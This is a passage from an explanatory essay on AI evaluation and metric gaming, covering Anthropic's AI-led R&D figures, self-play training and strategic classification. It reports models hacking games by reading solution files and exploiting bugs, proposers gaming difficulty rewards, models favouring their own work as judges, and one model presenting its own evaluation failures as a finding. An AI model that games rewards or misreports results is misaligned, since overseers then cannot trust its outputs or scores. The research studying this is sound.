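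METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, using one of two Claude models, assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants couldn't hold back awkward tasks, but the result applies to only one task. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it also doesn't show how much time either one saves over working without AI.

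### A company's rating of its own research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, also introduced figures on how much of the company's research and development Claude does. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised.

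IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did this work and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated each kind of work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work reached full autonomy.

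The company supplied the tasks and used its own model, Claude, for the ratings. Two copies of Claude probably make similar mistakes, so their ratings are not independent. The sample is also more likely to include work that leaves a written record than ideas nobody wrote down, which could make Claude's share look too high.

The result depends heavily on how the rater distinguishes working with people from leading. More than 90% of the work counted as collaboration or higher, so at least 64% fell just short of "led". If a slightly more generous rater counted an eighth of that work as "led", the share of work in that category would rise from 26% to 34%. If Anthropic measured both months the same way, a rise from less than 1% in six months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the rater, but much of it could be work that was already close to counting as "led".

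The published figures don't show the size of these possible biases or even their overall direction. It's also unclear which way Anthropic would want to skew the results, since a high share might impress investors while a low one might reassure people who worry about AI building its own successors. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor these measures.

Outside evaluators can still be limited in what they publish. METR saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors, which is a reasonable motive. Readers can't check whether the remaining evidence is typical of what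 METR saw, although METR could tell them where its findings depended on the missing material.

### Models that prefer their own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own everyday work, such as planning research and designing charts. Its staff choose the tasks and grade the results against the standard they expect of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of capability. An evaluator who chose different tasks might have found them level here too.

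Epoch's choice of tasks also makes it hard to compare scores over time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task in an earlier round because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. If a model scores 60% on five tasks and 100% on a sixth, dropping the sixth lowers its average from 67% to 60%, even though the model is no worse. Epoch had a good reason to drop an uninformative task, but a flat or falling average may then hide progress.

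The models were less reliable as judges. In the November tests, Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by humans. If Claude has the same tendency when it assesses ordinary conversations, some of the successes counted in the Economic Index are failures, and the time horizons of 3.5 and 19 hours are too long. Newsroom America reports that METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than humans.

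A model can also misjudge what its results mean. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Using those runs to estimate difficulty would have made the tasks look harder than they were.

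That was most likely an honest mistake, and a model can also honestly prefer its own work. If it writes by the same standards it uses to judge, it will rate its own writing highly. To look for gaming, an evaluator could have a model judge the same pairs of answers twice, once when its verdict affects its own score and once when it doesn't. If the model favours its own work more strongly when its score is at stake, honest error can't fully explain the preference.

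## What do AI systems do when they are rewarded for proposing hard tasks?

AI developers sometimes train one model on tasks that another model invents, and reward the second model for making the tasks hard. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, so a bias towards difficulty can come from the training itself and not only from mistakes.

In self-play training, a proposer invents tasks and a solver attempts them. It is called self-play because the two are often copies of one model, or a single model with two different prompts. Developers use it because good training tasks run out. A solver that learns by trial and error learns nothing from problems it never solves, because every attempt scores zero, and little from problems it always solves. A proposer can supply problems in between and make them harder as the solver improves.

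The usual measure of difficulty is the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. A common reward for the proposer is

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

The proposer's reward is 0.25 if the solver succeeds in six of eight attempts and 0.75 if it succeeds in two. Tasks that the solver never solves earn no reward, so the proposer has no incentive to propose impossible ones.

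Tasks with a low solve rate really are hard for the solver, so a proposer can't raise this reward just by describing its tasks as harder, the way a hospital can raise its score by recording more diagnoses. But the reward measures only difficulty, and the developer wants tasks that teach the solver something.

### Hard tasks that teach nothing

With eight attempts, the proposer earns the highest possible reward, 0.875, for a task that the solver gets right exactly once. The reward is the same whether the solver succeeded by luck or by reasoning it could learn to repeat.

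Nearly hopeless tasks are still a poor bet for the proposer. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all eight usually fail, and the average reward is only 0.13. For a chance p on each attempt, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

The proposer's reward peaks at about 0.65 when p, the solver's success rate, is about 26%. The proposer can earn almost exactly this maximum with a task that teaches the solver nothing, even though that level of difficulty seems sensible for teaching. For example, it could write a program that picks one of four cards at random, then ask the solver which card was picked. The solver can only guess, so it is right 25% of the time.

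### Theorems joined by "or"

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for much longer than earlier researchers had, and found that the proposer's tasks got worse as it learned to exploit its reward. They worked in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the solver couldn't succeed by guessing an answer. They started with a large collection of problems, mostly grade school to undergraduate level, that software had translated into Lean. They removed easy problems and ones that looked false, and aimed to solve as many of the remaining 3,323 theorems as possible.

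The solver, the proposer and a judge called the guide all started as copies of the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every theorem. For each theorem still unsolved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related statement, and the solver made eight attempts at that too. The solver then trained on its correct proofs, except those of theorems it had proved in more than half of its attempts.

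The proposer earned 1 − s, with nothing for theorems that the solver never proved or for the easiest 30% of its inventions. The researchers multiplied this by a score from the guide:

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the unsolved theorem ran from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy was 1 if the theorem had unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it didn't. A complexity of 3 or 4 set the whole score to zero, and no score could fall below zero. Suppose the solver proves each of two invented theorems in one of eight attempts, and both have a relevance of 4 and no unnecessary assumptions. The first has a single clear conclusion and a guide score of 7, so the proposer earns 7 × 0.875 = 6.1 before the researchers rescale the rewards. The proposer earns nothing for the second because its conclusion is a string of unrelated alternatives,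 which sets its score to zero.

When the researchers removed the guide, the share of invented theorems with conclusions joined by "or" rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the original length.

Using "or" probably earns a proposer more reward because "A or B or C or D" is true if any one part is true. A proposer can take a theorem that the solver can prove and add three false statements, and the whole statement remains provable. The solver then has to find the provable part. If it picked a part at random on each attempt, it would succeed 25% of the time.

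Without the guide, the proposer produced far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, so the solver had more to train on. The extra theorems didn't help it prove the original ones.

The damage was modest, though. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of original theorems solved so far and projected that it would level off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of about 53 theorems. When they refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the projection had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and they advise caution about smaller differences. If both projections have independent errors of that size, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. Refitting also doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ from the first. The version with the guide was ahead at every point in training, which is somewhat better evidence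 of a real difference, although a running total that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead.

Other changes mattered more than removing the guide. In one version, the proposer had no guide and didn't see the unsolved theorems. It wrote many hard theorems, but the solver did no better than when it trained on the original theorems alone. In another version, the researchers didn't train the proposer, so it couldn't learn to exploit its reward. But the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer tended to write, and the results were worse than with a trained proposer and no guide. A proposer that could adapt was apparently more useful, even if it gamed its reward somewhat.

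The full method's projected solve rate was 7% higher than that of training on the original theorems alone. After 6.3 million attempts in total, the small model had solved more of the theorems than a version almost 100 times larger did in four attempts at each.

The proposer also needs a solver whose results vary. With a different training method, the solver's attempts at each theorem became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer received no reward in either case and stopped learning.

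### A proposer that copied its example

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how much a task would teach the solver. A model learns by small changes to its parameters, and a mathematical object called the gradient gives the direction of each change. The method computes one gradient, g, from a proposed task with a verified solution, and another, r, from reference problems that represent the skill the developer wants. A small training step of size η on the proposed task reduces the solver's error on the reference problems by about

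η (g · r)

The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between g and r, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Because the reward depends only on the angle, the proposer can't earn more just by finding tasks with large gradients. As before, the proposer earns nothing for tasks that the solver always or never solves. The card question should score badly, because learning to name one card doesn't help with the reference problems.

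One coding experiment used a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems, which the proposer never saw, as the reference. Over three runs, the solver averaged 58.4% on coding tests and 50.4% on mathematics tests, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% under a plain difficulty reward. The mathematics gain is uncertain because results varied by almost three points from run to run. The plain difficulty reward did no better on mathematics than a single run in which the proposer had no reward of its own, which scored 48.0%.

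A second experiment used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems. The proposer saw a "seed", a theorem that the solver had already proved, and wrote a new theorem based on it. The reward compared the new theorem's gradient with the seed's. Resubmitting the seed is an easy way to match its gradient, and the proposer learned to do this. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, with a word overlap above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an audit of round 39, 77.5% were the seed with different names. Under the difficulty reward, copying had fallen below 1% by round 40.

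The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct words and symbols the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 now earns 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.28. Copying stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150.

Over much of the training, the system rewarded for novelty alone solved an average of 8 fewer of the original theorems than the system rewarded for difficulty. The system rewarded for gradient alignment alone solved 3 more, and the one with the combined reward for novelty and gradient alignment solved 14 more. These differences are small out of 3,323 theorems, and the researchers ran each method only once. After 150 rounds, the system with the combined reward had solved 2,031 theorems and the one with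 the difficulty reward had solved 2,010. *CompassPlay* also reports that the system with the combined reward took only 93 rounds to match the other's final total, using 40% less computing time. But progress is slow by that stage, so a lead of 21 theorems can represent many rounds, and a slightly luckier run with the difficulty reward could have erased much of the saving.

The difficulty reward gave the proposer little reason to copy a theorem that the solver could already prove, because easy theorems scored low. The new gradient reward favored theorems that resembled something useful, so a copy was ideal. The novelty factor is also a proxy, because it compares wording. A proposer could restate the seed in different notation, which would overlap little with the original but give the solver nothing new to learn. There is no sign that this happened, but the audit reversed only changes of name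 and spacing, so it could have missed such restatements.

The copying also depended on what the proposer could see. In the theorem experiment, the proposer saw the seed as an example, and its reward was based on that same seed. In the coding experiment, it never saw the reference problems, so it couldn't copy them.

### What the defences leave open

A validity check can rule out broken tasks. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes practical planning problems, each with a mathematical version and working code. It gets no reward unless standard optimisation software can find a best answer to the mathematical version, and only a reduced reward if its own code gives a different answer. The rest of the reward depends on the problem's structure, such as how many variables it actually uses and how closely its constraints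 are linked. Jiang and colleagues found that this structure-based reward worked better than one based on solve rates.

A valid problem can still be useless. Lean's proof checking is about as strict a check as exists, and it had accepted at least one proof of every "or" theorem that earned Bailey and colleagues' proposer a reward. A proposer can also game a structure score. Jiang and colleagues penalise duplicated parts, but a proposer might still link constraints in ways that no real planner would.

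Validity is harder to establish when nothing can check the answers. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had a model invent arithmetic and algebra problems and treated the solver's most common answer as correct. The proposer received a reward of 1 if the solver's answers were neither all the same nor all different, and 0 otherwise. It could get that reward as easily with an ambiguous question as with a hard one, for example if the solver read the question one way in five attempts and another way in three. The method still raised accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79% to 95%, perhaps because arithmetic is seldom ambiguous.

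*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) instead rewarded agreement. A model invented tasks that it could or couldn't do, and was rewarded when its repeated judgments of a task agreed. It drifted towards tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex. Among other filters, the researchers removed tasks containing words such as "image" and "video", because a text-only model readily agrees that it can't produce those.

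A band of allowed solve rates removes the extra reward for the hardest tasks. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as useful if the solver solves it in one, two or three of eight attempts, and treats all such tasks alike. The card question would still fall within the band 79% of the time.

Running the solver can also be slow, since one attempt at a software task may take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a task would fall within the band. They rewarded the proposer for valid tasks that the probe rated highly. In one coding experiment, the share of tasks in the band rose from 10% to 20%, but the share on the most common topic, sorting, rose from 32% to about 74%. Once a proposer has found one kind of task that the probe rates highly, the reward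 does little to encourage other kinds. Using the lower of two probes' ratings reduced the top topic's share only to 69%, and the share of tasks in the band fell to 17%.

A quality score can penalize flaws in a task that the solve rate doesn't capture. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) rewarded the proposer for requests that the solver answered badly, according to an automatic rater. Some runs degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". The solver also gamed the rater by answering most requests in the programming language Python, even when that clearly didn't help. The researchers then added a quality score of up to seven points from a fixed copy of the original model, for things like a clear request and a useful answer. With this score, they found they could continue training more or less indefinitely, but it raised the win rate against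 the original model by only half a percentage point on a standard test of following instructions.

Once a judge's score is part of the reward, a proposer can earn more by exploiting the judge's errors. Bailey and colleagues' guide stayed fixed for 200 rounds while the proposer kept changing, so the proposer had many chances to find theorems that the guide overrated. The guide's average score started high and stayed high, but that could happen whether the proposer was good or had learned to exploit the guide. The number of original theorems solved is a better check because it isn't calculated from the guide's scores.

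The guide and the proposer also started as copies of the same model, so they may have shared blind spots. The guide's rubric told it to mark down flaws that the researchers had already found in invented theorems during a long trial run. They expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, and suggest training it on which invented theorems soon led to a solution. That would make it harder to fool with theorems that only look relevant, but its training data would then come from the loop it is supposed to supervise.

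Rewarding the proposer for what the solver learns comes closest to what the developer wants. *CompassPlay* describes a method called SOAR, which trains a copy of the solver on a group of invented problems and rewards the proposer according to how much the copy's accuracy on reference problems improves. Card questions would earn nothing except by chance. However, SOAR takes a lot of computing. In the version that *CompassPlay* tested, each step of training the proposer took 16 short training runs. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one processor), while 200 steps with the gradient reward took 95. That version also gave all 64 problems in a group the same reward, so a useless problem could earn a high reward if it was grouped with good ones.

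The solver trained with SOAR also finished with lower coding accuracy than the original model (42% compared with 47%). This was a single run of a reimplementation that differed from the original method in five ways, so it is better evidence of the resources SOAR needs than of what it can achieve. Even in a precise version that needed few resources, the proposer could still coach the solver specifically for the reference problems.

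### Making the proposer go first

An older design from robotics and simulated worlds makes the proposer do each task before the solver tries it. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, called the proposer Alice and the solver Bob. Alice moves around a simulated world, changes a few things and stops. Bob must then either undo what she did or, if the world resets, repeat it. If Alice takes a time t_A and Bob takes t_B, her reward is proportional to

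max(0, t_B − t_A)

If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob needs 30, Alice earns 20 units. If she takes 40 and he needs 30, she earns nothing. Her best strategy is therefore to find the simplest tasks that Bob can't yet do. The design works only if the world is nearly reversible or can be reset, so it wouldn't suit a task like breaking an egg, which can't be undone.

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm. One agent, Alice, moved objects around on a table, and another, Bob, had to reproduce the arrangement from the same starting point. Alice earned 5 points if Bob failed and 1 point for a valid arrangement, and lost 3 if any object ended up outside the permitted area. Every arrangement was achievable because Alice had just made it, and when Bob failed, it could learn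 by imitating Alice's movements. Bob was later able to set a table and stack blocks without having trained specifically on those tasks.

Alice's demonstration of a task doesn't show that the task is worth learning, or that she could do it again. Plappert and colleagues point out that she may reach an arrangement by accident. They trained Bob on her movements only when he had failed, so that he wouldn't learn clumsy solutions to tasks he could already do. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) notes that Alice's goals can still be too complex for Bob, and that designers can add penalties by hand for unwanted kinds of goal. Those penalties again require someone to foresee the problem.

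Demonstrations can be even less useful for written tasks. A proposer can quickly multiply two very large prime numbers and ask the solver to find the factors. It can prove that the task has an answer, but the solver may never find it. The proposer would score well with this task under a rule that rewards every failure, but not under the rule that rewards only tasks the solver sometimes solves.

### Harder tasks and more cheating

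That rule depends on the solver's successes being real. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in simple games and automatically recorded how often AI models used them. The models could access files that included the game's solution and its source code, which contained a bug they could exploit.

To study how difficulty affects hacking, the researchers had five models play three games. They made Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word, harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. They raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, from three to seven, and scrambled a sliding-tile puzzle with up to 50 random moves instead of 5. Each model played each game ten times at each of five difficulty levels, for a total of 750 games. For most models and games, the share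 of games with a hack rose steadily with difficulty.

A model gains more from cheating when it is unlikely to succeed honestly. In one example, a model with only two guesses at Wordle read the source code and noticed that the game filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to enter a single letter and let the game reveal the rest, but then found the file with the answer and used that instead.

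Ten games per level is a small sample, so the rate for any one model and level is rough. Some of the hacks may also have been accidental. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model can trigger a bug without meaning to, and that a model may open a file out of curiosity. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, so a careless player has many more chances to make an illegal move on the harder version. But accidents don't explain the cases where models describe the bug in their reasoning and decide to exploit it. In a separate test of ten consecutive Wordle games, models that cheated once almost always cheated again.

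Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but didn't stop them. Models also cheated less when the researchers hid the solution file more deeply. Reading the solution reliably raised win rates, while exploiting the bugs helped only in some games.

Extra credit for hard tasks magnifies the effect of these false successes. Suppose an agent of ability 0 cheats successfully on 20% of tasks, whatever their difficulty, and does the rest honestly. On tasks of difficulty 0 it succeeds 60% of the time, and the Rasch estimate rates it log(0.6/0.4), or 0.4. On tasks of difficulty 3, it would succeed about 5% of the time if it never cheated. With the cheating it succeeds 24% of the time, and its rating is

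3 + log(0.24/0.76) = 1.8

The same rate of cheating adds 0.4 logits to the agent's rating on the easier tasks and 1.8 on the harder ones. On still harder tasks, almost every success is false, so the success rate levels off at 20% and each extra logit of difficulty adds nearly a full logit to the rating. The gap is larger if the agent cheats less on easier tasks, as most of the models did. With a cheating rate of 5% on the tasks of difficulty 0, its rating there would be only 0.1.

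In self-play, false successes can also reward the proposer for impossible tasks. Such a task normally earns it nothing, but if the solver cheats successfully in one of eight attempts, the solve rate is 1/8 and the proposer earns 0.875, the most it can get for any task. The solver then trains on the cheat as if it were a correct solution. Cheating is harder in Lean, because the computer must accept the solver's proof. It is easier in the coding version of Chen and colleagues' method, where the proposer writes five tests for each program and the solver's reward is the share it passes. If a test is wrong, a correct program can fail it, and the solver can earn more by writing whatever passes.

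## How much weight should a score give to difficulty evidence that agents can alter?

An insurer that pads its records and a solver that cheats on hard tasks are both responding to a scoring rule. An evaluator who can predict the response can account for it when choosing the rule, for example by giving less weight to evidence of difficulty that agents can alter.

### Raising the bar to allow for padding

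In Hardt and colleagues' game, Jury publishes a classification rule and Contestant can change its features in response. Both players know how much each change would reduce Contestant's payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so it will change its features to get accepted if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 2. Jury wants to classify as many contestants as possible correctly, where the correct classification depends on their original features.

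Suppose a professional body wants to give an "expert" badge to engineers whose projects have a true difficulty above 3. Engineers can raise their recorded difficulty with extra paperwork, and they will do enough to add up to 2 points if it gets them the badge. If the body sets the cutoff at 3, engineers with projects between 1 and 3 will pad their records and get the badge too. If it sets the cutoff at 5, the badge goes only to engineers with projects harder than 3, as intended. But those between 3 and 5 have to exaggerate to get it, so an honest engineer with projects of difficulty 4 is turned away.

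The best rule is this easy to find only if costs have a simple form. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where each state is assigned a number and the cost of a move is the increase in that number, or zero if it falls. For general costs, they prove that no efficient algorithm can always get close to the best rule unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they make a move between any two states free in at least one direction. For example, if replacing a record of kidney disease with one of heart failure costs a hospital something, the reverse change must be free.

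### The best weight in a simple model

A badge is all or nothing, but most difficulty-adjusted scores vary continuously, so the evaluator has to choose a weight instead of a cutoff. Let each agent's raw performance be

performance = ability − difficulty + noise

In the Rasch model, this is the log odds of success. The evaluator adds b times the difficulty that the agent reports:

score = performance + b × reported difficulty

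If all reports are honest, the right weight is 1, because difficulty then cancels out. Now let the agent inflate its report by m, at a cost of c × m²/2, so that each further bit of padding costs more than the last. The padding adds b × m to its score. The agent stops when the next bit would cost as much as it gains, which happens at m = b/c. The score is then

score = ability − (1 − b) × difficulty + b²/c + noise

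If c is the same for everyone, so is the padding term. The evaluator can set b to 1, subtract 1/c from every score, and measure ability as accurately as if nobody had padded. Medicare's across-the-board deduction works this way. Everyone still wastes effort on padding, though, and any agent that stops will be rated too low.

Usually c varies. One hospital has a team of professional coders, and another leaves the job to tired junior doctors. The evaluator can subtract only the average padding, so the scores partly measure who is good at it. Suppose that difficulty and 1/c are independent and each has a variance of 1. Leaving aside the noise, the variance of the error in the score is

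(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term comes from difficulty the score doesn't correct for, and the second from uneven padding. The total is smallest at a weight of about 0.59, where 1 − b = 2b³.

| Weight b | Error from uncorrected difficulty | Error from uneven padding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, correcting fully for reported difficulty is no more accurate than ignoring it.

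The mathematics comes from *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), which covers any evaluator trying to learn a hidden trait from data that agents can manipulate. One of its examples is a search engine that ranks websites by relevance when some site owners are better than others at pushing their pages up the rankings.

They compare the best weight with the one an evaluator would reach by trial and error. An evaluator who starts with a weight of 1 might audit some tasks each year, work out how well the reports predict true difficulty, and reset the weight to match. In this example, the weight would go from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settle at 0.68, where it is right for the reports that agents make in response to it.

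Frankel and Kartik prove that the evaluator can always do better with a slightly lower weight. Setting the weight a little below 0.68 hardly affects how well the evaluator uses the reports it gets, but agents pad less, so the reports become more informative.

The evaluator then has to stick to the lower weight. Once agents have adjusted to 0.59, a fresh analysis of their reports will give 0.74 as the best weight. If agents expect the evaluator to switch to it, they will pad more. Frankel and Kartik think competition makes such restraint difficult, because a college that underuses applicants' test scores loses out to colleges that use them fully. An evaluator who publishes the reports along with the scores has a similar problem, since readers can apply the higher weight themselves. In this example, restraint reduces the error only from 0.32 to 0.29, and most of the benefit comes from accounting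 for padding at all.

The best weight also depends on the stakes and on how much agents differ in their cost of padding. If a point on the score is worth twice as much, agents pad twice as much at any given weight, and the best weight falls to 0.42. If agents hardly differ in their cost of padding, so that 1/c has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the best weight is 0.98. It can exceed 1 when padding varies little and agents with easy tasks do most of it, because the reports then understate the difference between hard and easy tasks, and a higher weight restores some of that difference.

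### Hard tasks still lose marks

With a weight of 0.59, each extra logit of difficulty lowers an agent's score by 0.41 logits. Suppose two surgeons don't pad their records, and one is half a logit more skilled but has patients who are two logits harder to treat. Her harder patients lower her score by 0.82 logits, so she scores 0.32 logits below her colleague.

A doctor who can choose her patients has a reason to choose easier ones. Fully correcting her score for difficulty removes that incentive if the records are accurate. An evaluator who gives recorded difficulty less weight, to discourage agents from exaggerating it, therefore also encourages them to avoid hard tasks.

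We can add this to the model by letting agents move to easier tasks, assuming that the effort this takes rises in the same way as the effort of padding and varies as much between agents. This adds (1 − b)⁴ to the error but raises the best weight only from 0.59 to 0.62. When New York's surgeons avoided severely ill patients, though, the main harm was to the patients rather than to the accuracy of the scores. An evaluator who wants to prevent this may have to choose a weight closer to 1 and accept more padding. But padding wastes effort, and cutting the weight from 1 to 0.59 reduces the effort agents put into it by about 65%.

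The evaluator can discount some evidence more than the rest, and Frankel and Kartik suggest relying less on whatever is easiest to manipulate. A credit score, for example, could give relatively more weight to the length of someone's credit history and less to how much of their credit limit they are using. If a patient's risk were the sum of two unrelated parts, one due to age and one due to diagnoses that the hospital can pad, the evaluator could correct fully for age and apply the 0.59 weight only to the diagnoses, so surgeons would not be penalized for having elderly patients. In practice, older people have more diagnoses, so the evaluator would have to work out the two weights together.

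### Does the agent get better or only look better?

So far, agents have responded only by padding, but they may also practise or take on harder work. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The policy will improve the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but it will produce only more contributions if people contribute because they are already good programmers. The company's past data could look the same in both cases.

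Extra credit for difficulty raises the same question. A school may find that pupils who tackle hard problems do better in mathematics. Rewarding pupils for attempting hard problems will raise standards if the problems teach them something. But if the pattern exists only because able pupils like hard problems, the reward will mostly change which problems the others attempt.

Miller and colleagues' proof implies that the school can't reliably reward improvement without working out which explanation is right, and past data alone generally can't settle that. The school could run an experiment in which it gives hard problems to randomly chosen pupils and later tests everyone on the same paper.

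Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a symptom, which doesn't itself cause improvement, can still help when the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause as well. Suppose a garage gets extra credit for every patch of corrosion it documents. If the easiest way to find more is to buy a better inspection lift, its repairs may improve too.

Changes to the rule can also serve as experiments. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that notices that its successful students tended to arrive for their campus visit in expensive cars. If it favours such applicants, families will rent expensive cars, the link with success will weaken, and the university will drop the criterion. If it favours good school grades, students will work harder and do better at university, so the link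 will hold. Under some simplifying assumptions, regularly refitting the rule therefore identifies the features that actually affect success.

However, this works only when people make real changes. A student who cheats in an exam learns nothing from it, so the results can't be used to measure the value of studying, even though knowledge of the subject does matter at university. False reports of difficulty are uninformative in the same way. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that all causal methods in this field need some assumptions about what causes what.

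In several recent models, agents can choose between gaming and improving. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, show that raising the cutoff to account for gaming can classify everyone correctly but miss a chance to help more people become qualified. If improving is the easiest way to pass, the evaluator should leave the cutoff unchanged. In the badge example, if taking on harder projects were easier than paperwork, a cutoff of 3 would encourage more engineers to do expert work.

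Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study responses that can raise people's true qualification. When the evaluator judges people by a single feature, the best cutoff lies between the original cutoff and the one that allows for pure gaming, which for the badge means between 3 and 5. But they assume that someone who acquires a feature becomes as likely to be qualified as people who already had it. This is plausible for coursework or professional training. It is less plausible for the parents who fill their attic with unread books, because the books would have to make their children do better at school.

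*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) assumes that improvement takes more effort than manipulation but tends to raise the score further. It finds that a firm that expects both responses sets a stricter cutoff for its own profit, and that more people improve as a by-product. For example, if paperwork can add at most 1 point to an engineer's score and training can add 3, an engineer who is 2 points short of the cutoff has to train to reach it.

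Padding a difficulty record may not fit that assumption, because an afternoon of paperwork can sometimes raise a rating more than a month of practice. When manipulation takes less effort than practice and raises the rating more, agents in this model have no reason to improve, however strict the cutoff.

### A ladder of harder tests

Improvement seems more worthwhile to an agent that will take more tests later, because it can use the same skill again. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies agents that move between levels, each harder than the last and with a higher reward. In every round, an agent can improve, which raises its real ability, or game, which takes less effort per point but raises only its result. A high result moves the agent up a level, a low one moves it down, and anything in between keeps it where it is.

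Between rounds, the agent keeps a share γ of its ability, and gaming leaves nothing behind. The agent values a reward in the next round at β times the same reward now. A unit of improvement therefore saves it some effort in the next round, and the net cost is

(1 − βγ) × cost of improvement

If gaming costs less than this limit, no choice of levels will get the agent to improve. With β and γ both at 0.8, the limit is 36% of the cost of improvement. In a one-off test, by comparison, the agent games whenever gaming costs less than improving.

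The spacing of the levels matters too. Huang and colleagues assume that higher levels also raise an agent's ability directly, as a top class might give a pupil better teaching. They suggest spacing the levels so that this boost just offsets the skills that agents lose between rounds. With smaller steps, agents can game their way up and let the boost raise their ability, while larger steps force them to keep working just to stay where they are. With the suggested spacing, agents can reach any level honestly, provided that the rewards are high enough and gaming costs enough. For the same β and γ, gaming must cost at least about 48% as much as improvement. Without the boost, no ladder can sustain ability above a certain limit.

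In a simulation where gaming took 27% as much effort as improving, an agent gamed its way to the fifth of eight levels and stayed there without ever improving. In another, where the effort needed for gaming was between the two limits, the agent gamed its way to the top of a five-level ladder in four rounds. It then repeatedly slipped down a level and gamed its way back. Around the ninth round, a single honest effort to improve was enough to keep it at the top.

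The same researchers' companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), treats promotion as partly random and compares an agent that never games with one that never improves. When the steps between levels are small, the agent that never games can do better in the long run, but under some rules completely unqualified agents reach very high levels.

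A ladder has an advantage over a difficulty correction because the evaluator sets the difficulty of each level, so agents have nothing to report, though they can still game the tests. The results also depend on ability lasting longer than the effects of gaming, which may not hold. For example, a garage might pay once for a template that adds corrosion to every job sheet. If the effects of gaming lasted as long as ability, the costs of gaming and of improving ability would shrink by the same proportion, and gaming would remain cheaper.

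### Unknown costs, imperfect agents and several audiences

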